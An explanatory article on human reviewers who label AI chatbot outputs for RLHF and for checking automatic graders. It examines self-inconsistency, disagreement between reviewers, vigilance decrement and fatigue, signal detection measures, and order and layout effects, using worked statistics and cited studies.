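# Human reviewers as the gold standard for AI outputs: fatigue, drift and screen layout as sources of label error

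## How people label AI outputs and what can go wrong in a label

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge the systems' outputs. A reviewer (also called an annotator, rater or labeller) reads one chatbot answer, or two side by side, and records a judgement, such as which answer is better, whether an answer is unsafe, or what score out of five it deserves. This judgement is called a label. Developers train models on labels and check automatic graders against them. In both cases they usually treat the labels as a gold standard, which means that when a machine's output differs from the label, they count the output as wrong.

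In training, labels matter most to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for adjusting a language model after its initial training on text. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) outlines four steps. First, people rank alternative outputs. Second, if several people ranked the same outputs, the developer combines their rankings. Third, the developer uses the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that can score any output. Finally, the developer fine-tunes the language model towards outputs that score well.

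Human reviewers now share this work with AI models. In *Lecture 7* of a course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that people were once assumed to be the only source of reliable feedback, but that this assumption failed quickly as models improved and could supply preferences at lower cost. Lambert also points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the textbook behind the course, that outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models. But people still do some of the work. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that it engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

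Mercor, a firm that supplies experts to train and evaluate models, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models. These figures come from 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on The Information. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys to do such work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). These sums cover more than labelling, so they are a better guide to the size of the trade than to the number of labels.

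### The path of a single label

Labeling starts with a model writing two answers to a prompt. Developers prefer answers from the model they are training or a close relative, because models write differently and preferences about one transfer imperfectly to another. A developer who buys labels from a vendor first agrees with the vendor on written instructions, which are often long and full of corner cases. The vendor then delivers the labels in weekly batches. Lambert describes a six-week contract of about $500,000, small by industry standards, in which much of the early material goes to waste while buyer and vendor narrow down what they want. The labels in one training set can therefore come from different weeks and from reviewers with different amounts of practice.

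Developers differ in what they show reviewers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a screen with the user's query, the candidate answers, the model's own analysis of what the user wanted, and reference notes. Reviewers score each answer separately on points such as factual grounding, safety and format before comparing the answers side by side.

After a reviewer submits a judgement, the developer stores it and cleans the data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected 972 judgements on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". It excluded 151 of them, about 16%, for incomplete answer pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour, and kept 821 from 87 people.

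More detail disappears before training. Some of Anthropic's early work used an eight-point preference scale that didn't allow ties, but Lambert notes that the reward model learned only from which answer the reviewer preferred. The training data therefore didn't show whether the reviewer had been certain or hesitant.

### Formats and uses

Reviewers most often label training data by choosing between two outputs. Some screens allow a tie and others force a choice, and on many the reviewer also indicates how large the difference is. On an approve-or-reject screen, the reviewer sees one output and marks it thumbs up or down, or safe or unsafe. On a rating screen, the reviewer gives one output a score, typically from 1 to 5. Developers mostly use these scores to supplement the choices they train on.

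The labeling format can change a reviewer's verdict. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 reviewers from a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of answers. Each reviewer judged the same pairs in two formats, scoring each answer alone and choosing between the two. The preference implied by a reviewer's scores matched their direct choice only 60% of the time, counting ties as a separate verdict. Most mismatches involved a tie in one format and a winner in the other; outright reversals made up about 12%. Some of this gap may reflect reviewers' inconsistency rather than the format, since they did the two tasks at different times and the comparison includes no repeat in the same format.

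*PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on teaching AI agents to respect privacy, tried two ways of using human labels in training. In one, a model judge (a language model that grades outputs in place of a person) uses the human labels for a prompt as guidance when it grades new answers to that prompt. In the other, a reward model learns from the labels across the whole training set and then scores new answers without being given any labels.

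Researchers and developers also use human labels to check automatic graders. For *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three non-expert reviewers compared 150 pairs of anonymised answers in randomised order, and the researchers reported the reviewers' majority verdicts next to those of four model judges. Developers similarly check safety classifiers by comparing the classifiers' flags with human ones. If the human verdict counts as the truth, a grader that answers correctly is marked wrong whenever the human label is mistaken.

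### Random and systematic error

Some label errors are random, meaning they are equally likely in either direction and independent across items and reviewers. Accidentally clicking the wrong button is a simple example. Other errors are systematic, meaning they tend to go in one direction under given conditions. Averaging many labels reduces random error but not systematic error.

Suppose that one of two answers is slightly better, and that 55% of reviewers would choose it. A single label is hardly better than a coin toss, but a majority of 101 reviewers picks the better answer about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost always does. Now suppose that the better answer is always on the right, and that something about the screen makes 10% of all reviewers switch from the right-hand answer to the left-hand one. Only 45% now choose the better answer, so adding reviewers makes the wrong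 result more likely. A majority of 101 picks the worse answer about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost always does.

Developers seldom collect close to 101 labels for one item. *PrivacyAlign* had a median of two reviewers per training prompt. Training a model on thousands of items averages out some of the errors across items instead, but it doesn't remove errors that recur in the same direction either.

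A chapter summary from the publisher Manning calls human data "high-noise/low-bias" compared with AI labels. If that is right, the way to fix bad labels is to collect more of them. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the description should hold when reviewers understand the task in the same way, have stable views, and use an interface that captures those views without systematic distortion. They accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality plausibly meet these conditions, but they are much less confident about questions of harm or political neutrality, where people may form a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind.

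They also have some evidence of bias. When they removed the most inconsistent reviewers from existing data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Purely random errors would mostly have cancelled out in the means, so the shift is hard to reconcile with "low-bias". However, inconsistent reviewers may also hold different views about harm, in which case part of the shift reflects which reviewers remained.

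### Why time and screen layout are suspects

The time of a review and the screen layout can change a label while the output stays the same, so any effect they have is error. An answer is no better because it appeared on the left or because a reviewer read it at ten in the morning. A preference for short answers is different because the reviewer is reacting to the answer itself, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a model should learn that preference.

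A reviewer's labels can change over time because of fatigue or drift. Fatigue is a decline in care or accuracy caused by the work already done in a session. Drift is any change over time in how a reviewer labels equivalent items, whether or not the reviewer is tired. Screen layout can produce position bias, a tendency to choose an output because of where it appears on the screen.

Reviewers' labels probably depend partly on timing and presentation. Ghafouri and colleagues cite decades of behavioural research in which the order of options and the presence of irrelevant alternatives influenced people's choices. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of the course that preferences drift both during and after labelling. Lambert's textbook adds that users of chat products may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it gives the same answer too quickly, even though they want answers sooner.

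It is less clear how large such effects are on real labelling screens. Lambert calls interface design "more of an art than a science" and says that researchers have not studied the influence of subtle changes well. An output's text is the same wherever and whenever it appears, so a developer can look for these effects only if the record includes the hour, the place in the queue and the position of each answer along with the verdict.

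### From choices to scores: the Bradley-Terry model

A reward model has to produce a number for each output, while reviewers mostly supply choices between pairs. Developers bridge the gap with a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden quality score, r, and that the chance of choosing one output over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

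P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A and B have equal scores, σ(0) = 0.5, so reviewers are equally likely to choose either. If A's score is 1.1 higher than B's, σ(1.1) = 1 / (1 + 0.33), or about 0.75, so three in four reviewers should choose A. Training starts from the recorded choices and searches for the scores that make them most probable.

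The formula has no term for the reviewer, the hour or the side of the screen. If A won three-quarters of its comparisons partly because it was on the left, its estimated quality still reflects the whole margin. Ghafouri and colleagues accept a 75% choice rate as a weak but real preference when the variation comes from people weighing legitimate considerations differently. They object that models of this family cannot distinguish this from variation that depends on surface wording or presentation order.

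### Sensitivity and criterion

Approve-or-reject work calls for a different tool, signal detection theory, which psychologists took up in the 1950s to study how people pick out faint signals. It separates sensitivity from criterion, which a plain error rate mixes together. For a reviewer who flags unsafe answers, sensitivity (d′) is how well they tell unsafe answers from safe ones. Unsafe answers give a stronger impression of danger on average, but the impressions overlap with those from safe answers. The criterion (c) is how strong the impression must be before the reviewer flags an answer. A reviewer with a high criterion lets through doubtful answers that one with a low criterion would flag.

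Both d′ and c are calculated from H, the share of unsafe answers that the reviewer flags, and F, the share of safe answers that the reviewer flags by mistake. The formulas are d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. The invented figures below show why the distinction matters.

| Reviewer | Flags among 100 unsafe answers | Flags among 100 safe answers | d′ | c |
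|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Later, more reluctant to flag | 69 | 7 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Later, less able to tell the difference | 69 | 31 | 1.0 | 0 |

A manager who counted only missed unsafe answers would see the same decline in both later cases. The reluctant reviewer can still tell safe from unsafe answers as well as before, but now demands more evidence before flagging one as unsafe, so the resulting errors lean systematically towards approval. The reviewer who has lost sensitivity makes more mistakes in both directions.

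### Agreement between reviewers

Developers often lack the known right answers that these rates require, so they use agreement instead, the share of items on which two reviewers give the same label. Raw agreement can make reviewers look more reliable than they are. Two reviewers who each approve 90% of items at random, without reading them, will still agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa, the usual correction, subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by one minus the agreement expected by chance. If the two reviewers agree on 91% of items, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A kappa of zero means agreement is no better than chance, and one means perfect agreement.

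In the experiment by Dsouza and Kovatchev, two reviewers who could pick either answer or neither gave the same verdict on 59% of pairs. Random picks in the same proportions would have agreed on about 36%. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and here penalizes opposite choices more than a choice against a tie, was 0.40. Preferences inferred from separate scores for each answer were about as consistent, with 54% agreement and a kappa of 0.38. This result does not support the common belief that choosing between answers is more reliable than scoring them.

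Labels can be wrong even when kappa is high. Reviewers who all see the same answer on the left share the same bias towards it, which may raise their agreement. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a reviewer who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will look perfectly consistent while measuring something other than what the developer meant. Comparing reviewers' labels with their own earlier ones removes differences of taste between people, but the labels can still differ. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants who judged the same pairs again after three days preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons.

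## How often reviewers contradict themselves

A reviewer who judges the same item twice may label it differently, even when the reviewer is rested and the screen is unchanged. Any effect of fatigue or layout adds to this inconsistency, so we need to know how large it is first.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports 68% self-agreement. If only two verdicts are possible and a reviewer gives their usual verdict on a pair with probability p each time, two labels match with probability p² + (1 − p)², because both can be the usual verdict or both can be the other one. This equals 0.68 when p is 0.8, so a reviewer who contradicts themselves on 32% of pairs would depart from their usual verdict on only 20% of labels.

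The same 68% would appear if the reviewer had a firm opinion on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the other 64%. That would be a very different dataset, since about a third of the labels would be reliable and the rest would carry no information about the reviewer's preferences. Two labels per item can't distinguish these cases, so a developer would need to show the same items several times.

### Honest disagreement

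Disagreement between two reviewers is harder to interpret than one reviewer's self-contradiction. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) gives several reasons for it other than carelessness: the item may be ambiguous, a reviewer may be unsure, several answers may be correct, or people may hold different views. All but the last can also make a reviewer contradict themselves. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should measure self-agreement as well as agreement between reviewers.

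In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists disagreed widely when they rated 360 AI answers to invented mental-health messages. After practising together for 90 minutes, they independently scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and the severity of potential harm. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the answers themselves, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the factors. Researchers commonly call values below 0.40 poor.

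The lowest figure was for how clearly the AI stated its own limits. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 on this factor. In an interview afterwards, Expert C explained that an answer earned a high grade only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Expert C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that Expert A scored 4.

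Expert C would probably have shown very high self-agreement on this factor, but even someone who assigned the same mix of scores at random would repeat about 85% of them. Experts A and C disagreed because they followed different rules, which either could have written down in advance. Averaging their scores gives about 3, which fits neither rule.

The evidence for principled disagreement is weaker on the other factors. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so Jafari and colleagues could not measure whether individual psychiatrists were consistent, and some of the remaining variation may be ordinary error. They argue that Expert C was also the strictest about harm. But they describe 5 as the best score on every factor in their methods and treat a high harm score as more harmful in their results, so it is unclear whether Expert C was strict or lenient about harm.

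Experts don't always disagree this much about emotional subjects. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 AI answers offering emotional support, and their agreement depended heavily on the factor they were rating. Their kappa was 0.80 on a factor called Soothe but only 0.40 on one called Endorse.

### Similar items, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for self-contradiction in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers by how much they liked them. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated requests to an AI by how harmful they were, from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find pairs of items that were very similar in meaning and scored by the same person, and they counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

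Neither percentage measures self-contradiction alone. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 involved identical answers, and only 44 involved identical answers from the same model. In the other 71 pairs, the answers differed, so the reviewer may have had good reason to score them differently. A robustness check in Ghafouri and colleagues' appendix uses the same similarity threshold but counts 43,933 pairs, 55% of them inconsistent. They don't explain the difference.

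The PluriHarms figure also counts expected differences in ratings as inconsistencies. It rests on seven pairs of requests, and in four of these Ghafouri and colleagues considered one request more harmful than the other. One such pair asked for descriptions of cruelty to a cat at two levels of detail. By the definitions in the appendix, 106 of the 240 gaps come from people who rated the more harmful request more than 15 points higher. A stricter count, limited to large gaps between equivalent requests and clear reversals of the expected order, finds 78 inconsistencies in the 673 rated pairs, or 12%.

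The 44 repeats of identical material in PRISM are more convincing. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored an accurate answer about geocaching as 89 and then 15. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the reviewer probably had no real preference, because there was nothing in the material to prefer. In 14 cases they thought the reviewer had formed an opinion on the spot. One of these reviewers scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model as 87 and later as 54, perhaps seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second. They attributed four cases to confusion or inattention, and one to a real but unsettled view.

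These categories are the researchers' interpretations, since nobody asked the reviewers what they had been thinking. Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, so the cases can't show how often reviewers give the same answer the same score twice.

The three pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent come closer to a rate. Reviewers scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. The averages also show whether the inconsistency leaned one way:

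| Pair of equivalent requests | Reviewers more than 30 points apart | Mean harm, first version | Mean harm, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

Individual reviewers' scores swung about as much between wordings for the app request as for the reactor request. The swings nearly cancelled out for the app, as random errors would, but the first wording of the reactor request raised the average score by 15 points, and adding reviewers would not have removed that difference. However, a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent. A layperson might reasonably see the two reactor requests as describing different dangers, because the first mentions ignoring alarms and the second mentions suppressing automatic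 shutdown.

### Removing inconsistent reviewers

The finding that filtering changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts depends on another measure of inconsistency. PluriHarms has no identical repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's ratings varied across different requests on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy. They divided this variance by the variance expected in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings were about as scattered within a theme as across all themes.

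People with below-median ratios rated requests 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than people with above-median ratios. The paper's abstract wrongly presents this gap between the two halves as the shift in mean ratings caused by filtering. If both halves supplied the same number of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues simulated majority verdicts by repeatedly drawing five reviewers for each request and checking whether most of them rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the verdict flipped for 17 requests when they drew only from the more consistent half of reviewers, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. They don't show how these counts lead to 18.6%. Some verdicts would presumably flip after removing any half of the reviewers, and a comparison with randomly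 chosen halves would have shown how many.

Filtering also changes whose views count. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic traits, politics, religion and psychological measures explained almost none of the variation in the ratio in PluriHarms. The filter therefore probably didn't remove mainly one demographic group, but it could still have removed a point of view. The correlation between a person's ratio and their average harm rating was −0.65, so filtering people by the ratio also largely filters them by how leniently they rate.

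A careful reviewer may even score worse on this ratio. Someone who accepts mild requests about self-harm and condemns graphic ones has a higher ratio on that theme than someone who condemns them all, but may be reading more closely. Part of the 13-point gap could therefore be a difference between case-by-case and blanket standards, with no error on either side. Hidden repeats, items shown again later without notice, would help to separate this difference from error. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by their measure would produce a better reward model.

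### Labelling again after a delay

Some reviewers are much steadier. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had eight people rate how similar the two AI answers in each pair were on a five-point scale. After a substantial delay, they rated some pairs again with the answers in reverse order. They gave exactly the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no score moved by more than one point.

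Two different people, by contrast, were more than one point apart in 16% to 22% of comparisons. Reviewers agreed with themselves more than with each other, which is consistent with their having stable but different standards. But with only 24 repeat scores, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none move by more than a point even if the true rate were 12%. Judging similarity may also be easier to repeat than judging quality.

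Together with the 68% from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, these figures suggest that people repeat their exact verdict on AI outputs roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the time. This is a rough starting point from two small samples with different tasks. It also doesn't fully exclude layout effects, because Qiu and colleagues reversed the order of the answers.

Labels that require more interpretation can be far less stable. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "contact" or "negotiation". The reader did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The segment boundaries were fairly stable, with a kappa of 0.47 to 0.73 between attempts. The kappa for the functions was only 0.17 to 0.29.

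Many of the changes were small shifts in where a function began. In two of the myths, the reader often started the same function one segment earlier or later than before, so the sequence of functions stayed much the same. Shvets regards this as reinterpretation rather than carelessness, since the texts have no correct labelling. But if a developer used one attempt as the gold standard, a model that reproduced another attempt perfectly would still get a poor score.

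The study can't show how typical this is, because it had only one reader, who also invented the labelling scheme, and the texts were ancient myths, which are very different from chatbot answers. The scheme consisted of category names without definitions, which probably left more room for reinterpretation than a vendor's detailed instructions would.

Long gaps also allow people to change their minds. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) ran ten sessions over two weeks, asking participants the same questions each time about which patient should receive a scarce kidney. It points out that answers may vary because of a passing mood or because the person's moral view has really changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) helps to distinguish these by showing participants the same six kidney-allocation choices twice in each session, for up to five sessions held as many as three days apart.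 A contradiction within one session is unlikely to be a considered change of view. If contradictions are more common between sessions, some of the extra ones may be real changes. This matters to developers because a real change of view, unlike random error, makes the old labels out of date.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether asking reviewers to explain their choices helps catch mistakes. Fifty people recruited online each saw 20 pairs of AI answers from a public Anthropic dataset and picked the better answer in each pair. In half of the trials, a new page then showed a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written reason. In four of these trials per participant, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

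Participants objected in only 18 of these 200 trials, so 91% of the swaps went unchallenged. In one trial, a participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the rejected answer, which wrongly described Lucifer itself as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The original choices may have had some basis. Wu used language models, with manual checks, to work out which answer each written reason described. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, the reason still fitted the answer the participant had originally chosen. In 21% it fitted the answer swapped in for it, and in 35.5% it was too vague to tell. Many participants evidently remembered something about their choice but did not notice, or did not mention, the swap.

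Nine participants didn't object during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. The 91% is therefore the share of swaps that went unreported, and the share that went unnoticed may be lower. Participants also couldn't see the two answers side by side when they wrote their reasons, though professional reviewers often can. Wu never asked them to choose again, so the experiment doesn't measure how often they would make the same choice twice.

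Wu's experiment does show that a fluent reason is poor evidence that the recorded label is right. The psychiatrists' interviews therefore call for some caution too, because they took place after the rating was finished, but Expert C's 332 identical scores are evidence of a fixed standard whatever Expert C said later. Written reasons can still be useful if someone compares them with the recorded choice. In Wu's experiment, that check could have caught up to 87 of the 200 swaps (18 open objections and 69 reasons that described the other answer).

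## How judgement changes during a long session

Even rested reviewers contradict themselves, and a long session may make their labels less reliable still. Research on this began in 1943, when the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test Mackworth designed to imitate the work. An observer watched a pointer step round a plain white background for two hours and reported the rare occasions when it jumped two steps at once. Detection fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

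Mackworth reported in 1948 that observers' performance declined during a long session, an effect psychologists now call the vigilance decrement. In their history of the subject, *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) note that urging observers to pay attention made no difference. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance could reduce or remove the decline.

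Detection can decline in much less than half an hour. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, describe a task in which it falls within three minutes. Observers watch a stream of images and respond only to those that stay on the screen for 1.12 seconds instead of the usual 0.8. Hemmerich and colleagues add that detection falls in a smooth curve, steeply and then more slowly, only when averaged across a group, and that individual observers rarely follow this pattern.

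### Lost sensitivity or a stricter criterion

Mackworth's observers reported fewer double jumps, but that alone doesn't show whether they had lost sensitivity (lower d′) or adopted a stricter criterion (higher c). False alarms help distinguish the two, because they become more common when sensitivity falls and rarer when the criterion tightens.

Two of the first experiments to apply this test, both from 1963, gave conflicting results. Broadbent and Gregory found that the criterion became stricter and sensitivity did not fall, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. In the 1970s, Swets reviewed about 30 further studies and concluded that the criterion almost always became stricter. Sensitivity (d′) sometimes fell as well, by about 20%. Parasuraman then found that sensitivity fell only if events came quickly, at least one every 2.5 seconds, and the observer had to compare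 each with a remembered standard.

A reviewer on an approve-or-reject screen also compares each output with a remembered standard, whereas a side-by-side screen shows both things to be compared. Parasuraman's rule would make a loss of sensitivity more likely on approve-or-reject screens, but it applies only when a new item appears at least every 2.5 seconds or so, and reading a chatbot answer takes longer. The rule also turned out to be too narrow. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in most of them, including some slow tasks and many in which observers could see both things at once.

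Part of that loss may come from how researchers calculate d′. Suppose an observer with a true d′ of 4 moves from a criterion of 0.5 to 1. The share of signals caught falls from 93% to 84%, and the false-alarm rate from 0.6% to 0.1%. In a record of 100 non-signals, both periods will often contain no false alarms. The researcher then sees fewer hits but no change in false alarms, and wrongly concludes that sensitivity has fallen.

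Thomson and colleagues showed how a stricter criterion can look like a loss of sensitivity. Their participants watched a series of words and reported any that named a four-legged animal. For one group, the other words included some animals without four legs, which were easy to report by mistake. When the researchers calculated d′ from all the words, sensitivity seemed to decline. When they used only the animal names, that decline disappeared, but the criterion still became stricter.

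Reviewers may also stop paying attention for a while. A reviewer might catch 84% of bad outputs and wrongly flag 16% of good ones when paying attention, but approve one output in five without reading it. Overall, this reviewer would catch 67% of bad outputs and wrongly flag 13% of good ones. The usual formulas then give a d′ of 1.6 and a c of 0.35, which looks like lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion, although neither changes while the reviewer is reading.

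McCarley and Yamani tried to measure such lapses separately by varying signal strength, since an observer who isn't looking misses even obvious signals. They found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. But when other researchers applied the method to a larger set of data, they found lapses instead of a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate conclude that measured losses of sensitivity can be artefacts, but that it is unwarranted to reject them in every situation. The stricter criterion is the better-established part of the decline.

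### How accuracy can hide fatigue

The two explanations have very different effects on a set of labels. If we know a reviewer's d′ and c, we can turn the earlier formulas round to find how often they flag bad outputs (the hit rate) and good ones (the false-alarm rate):

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ, the inverse of z, gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For a fresh reviewer with d′ = 2 and c = 0, the hit rate is Φ(1), or 84%, and the false-alarm rate is Φ(−1), or 16%.

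If 10% of the outputs are bad, accuracy (the share of labels that are right) is 0.1 times the hit rate plus 0.9 times the share of good outputs the reviewer approves.

| Reviewer | d′ | c | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| Stricter criterion | 2 | 0.5 | 69% | 7% | 91% |
| Lower sensitivity | 1.5 | 0 | 77% | 23% | 77% |
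| Both changes | 1.5 | 0.5 | 60% | 11% | 86% |

The reviewer with the stricter criterion becomes more accurate overall, despite missing almost twice as many bad outputs. Among 1,000 outputs, this reviewer misses 31 of the 100 bad ones instead of 16, but wrongly flags 60 good ones instead of 143. The drop in wrong flags outweighs the extra misses because 900 of the outputs are good.

The last row is more worrying because the reviewer has become worse at telling good outputs from bad and misses 40% of the bad ones, yet overall accuracy is slightly higher than at the start of the session. A developer who tracked only accuracy would see no sign of fatigue. A reviewer who approved everything without reading would be right 90% of the time. A reviewer with d′ = 2 would be most accurate, at about 93%, with c set at 1.1, which would let through more than half of the bad outputs.

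To notice these changes, a developer has to count missed bad outputs separately from wrongly flagged good ones. A stricter criterion for flagging isn't always a fault. If wrong flags cause serious problems and missed bad outputs do little harm, the second reviewer's labels are better than the first's.

### Labelling is not radar watching

Mackworth's observers usually had nothing to report, and they couldn't control the pace at which the brief signals arrived. Reviewers have to judge every item, and the output stays on the screen until they do. Bad outputs may also be far more common than Mackworth's double jumps. Hemmerich and colleagues report that people perform better when they control the pace. They also discuss Peter Hancock's argument that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where an experimenter imposes a dull watch on people with little reason to care.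 They reject the strong form of this argument because drivers of partly automated cars also become worse at noticing critical events.

Reading mammograms (breast X-rays) resembles labelling more than watching radar does. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed the decisions of 360 experts on the mammograms of more than a million women in England. The experts worked at their own pace and recorded a decision for each woman. The share of cancers they detected did not fall significantly over runs of up to 200 women without a 20-minute break.

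The experts recalled fewer women for further tests as a session went on. The share recalled fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th woman, and the average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds. Most of the extra recalls at the start were false alarms. In part of the data, two experts read the same mammograms in opposite orders and both recalled fewer women as they went on, so the decline can't be due to healthier women coming later in the queue. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the experts' criterion for recall became stricter while their sensitivity stayed the same.

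This is good evidence against a collapse in detection, but it does not rule out a moderate decline. The estimated odds of detecting a cancer fell by 0.2% for every five additional women, with a 95% confidence interval from a 0.6% fall to a 0.08% rise. Compounded over 200 women, that interval runs from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about 3%. An earlier Norwegian study, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, found 5% fewer cancers detected per woman after the first 100 cases, and 19% fewer false alarms.

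### Later items in a batch

In experiments with text labels, reviewers also flag fewer items as they go on. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, analysed labels from 908 American reviewers recruited online, who each checked a batch of 50 tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. According to the fitted trend, they were 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. At the start of a batch, they called 28% to 35% of tweets hateful and 55% to 62% offensive, depending on the screen design.

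The design makes it hard to be sure that position caused these declines. The researchers shuffled 3,000 tweets into 60 batches but showed all 15 reviewers of a batch the same order. Each tweet therefore appeared in only one position, so a run of milder tweets near the end of several batches would look like fatigue.

The published standard errors are also about as small as they would be if all 44,550 labels were independent, but 15 reviewers often labelled the same tweet. If those 15 always agreed, the true standard errors would be almost four times larger, and neither decline would be clearly distinguishable from chance. Reviewers don't agree that closely, so the true standard errors are somewhere between the two.

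Two of the five screen designs avoid the problem. In both, reviewers answered one question for all 50 tweets, then went through them again to answer the other. According to the fitted lines, reviewers halfway through the batch called about 59% of tweets offensive if they answered the offensiveness question on the first pass, and about 54% if they answered it on the second. Both groups saw the same tweets in the same order, so tweet order can't explain the gap. For hate speech, the figures were 33% and 32%.

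This comparison gives some evidence that the work already done affects judgement, at least for offensive language. However, only about 180 people used each design, and having just judged every tweet for hate may change what a person finds offensive. Beck and colleagues suspect fatigue or boredom but say their data can't identify the cause.

Students' work seems to receive lower grades when it is marked late in the grading order. In the working paper *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, Pei, Wang and Li examined records from Canvas, an online system for marking assignments, at a large American university. After exclusions, the main sample contained 10 million grades. Assignments graded 51st to 60th scored 0.2 standard deviations lower than the first ten, after adjustment for differences between students, courses and graders. Graders' comments on assignments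 they graded later were also more negative and less polite.

Lecturers might have put off weaker assignments until the end, which would produce the same pattern. Canvas helps rule this out because it lists submissions by surname, and many graders work down the list from A to Z. Students with surnames late in the alphabet got lower grades under this order than when the order was roughly random. According to *Keeping up with the Joneses?* (UMSI News, University of Michigan, 2024), about 5% of graders worked from Z to A, and for them the gap reversed. If late-alphabet students did worse work, they should have got lower grades from these graders too.

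The size of the surname effect is unclear. The paper's text reports a loss of 0.15 standard deviations for students with surnames from U to Z, but its graph shows only about 0.02. UMSI News reports that students with late surnames lose 0.3 points out of 100 and those with early surnames gain the same amount. That fits the graph better, since 0.3 points equals 0.02 standard deviations if scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. For 0.3 points to equal 0.15 standard deviations, the standard deviation would have to be only 2 points. The evidence that best isolates grading order therefore suggests a small average effect. Surname order moves a typical student only part of the way down the queue, so the difference between the first and last assignments could be larger.

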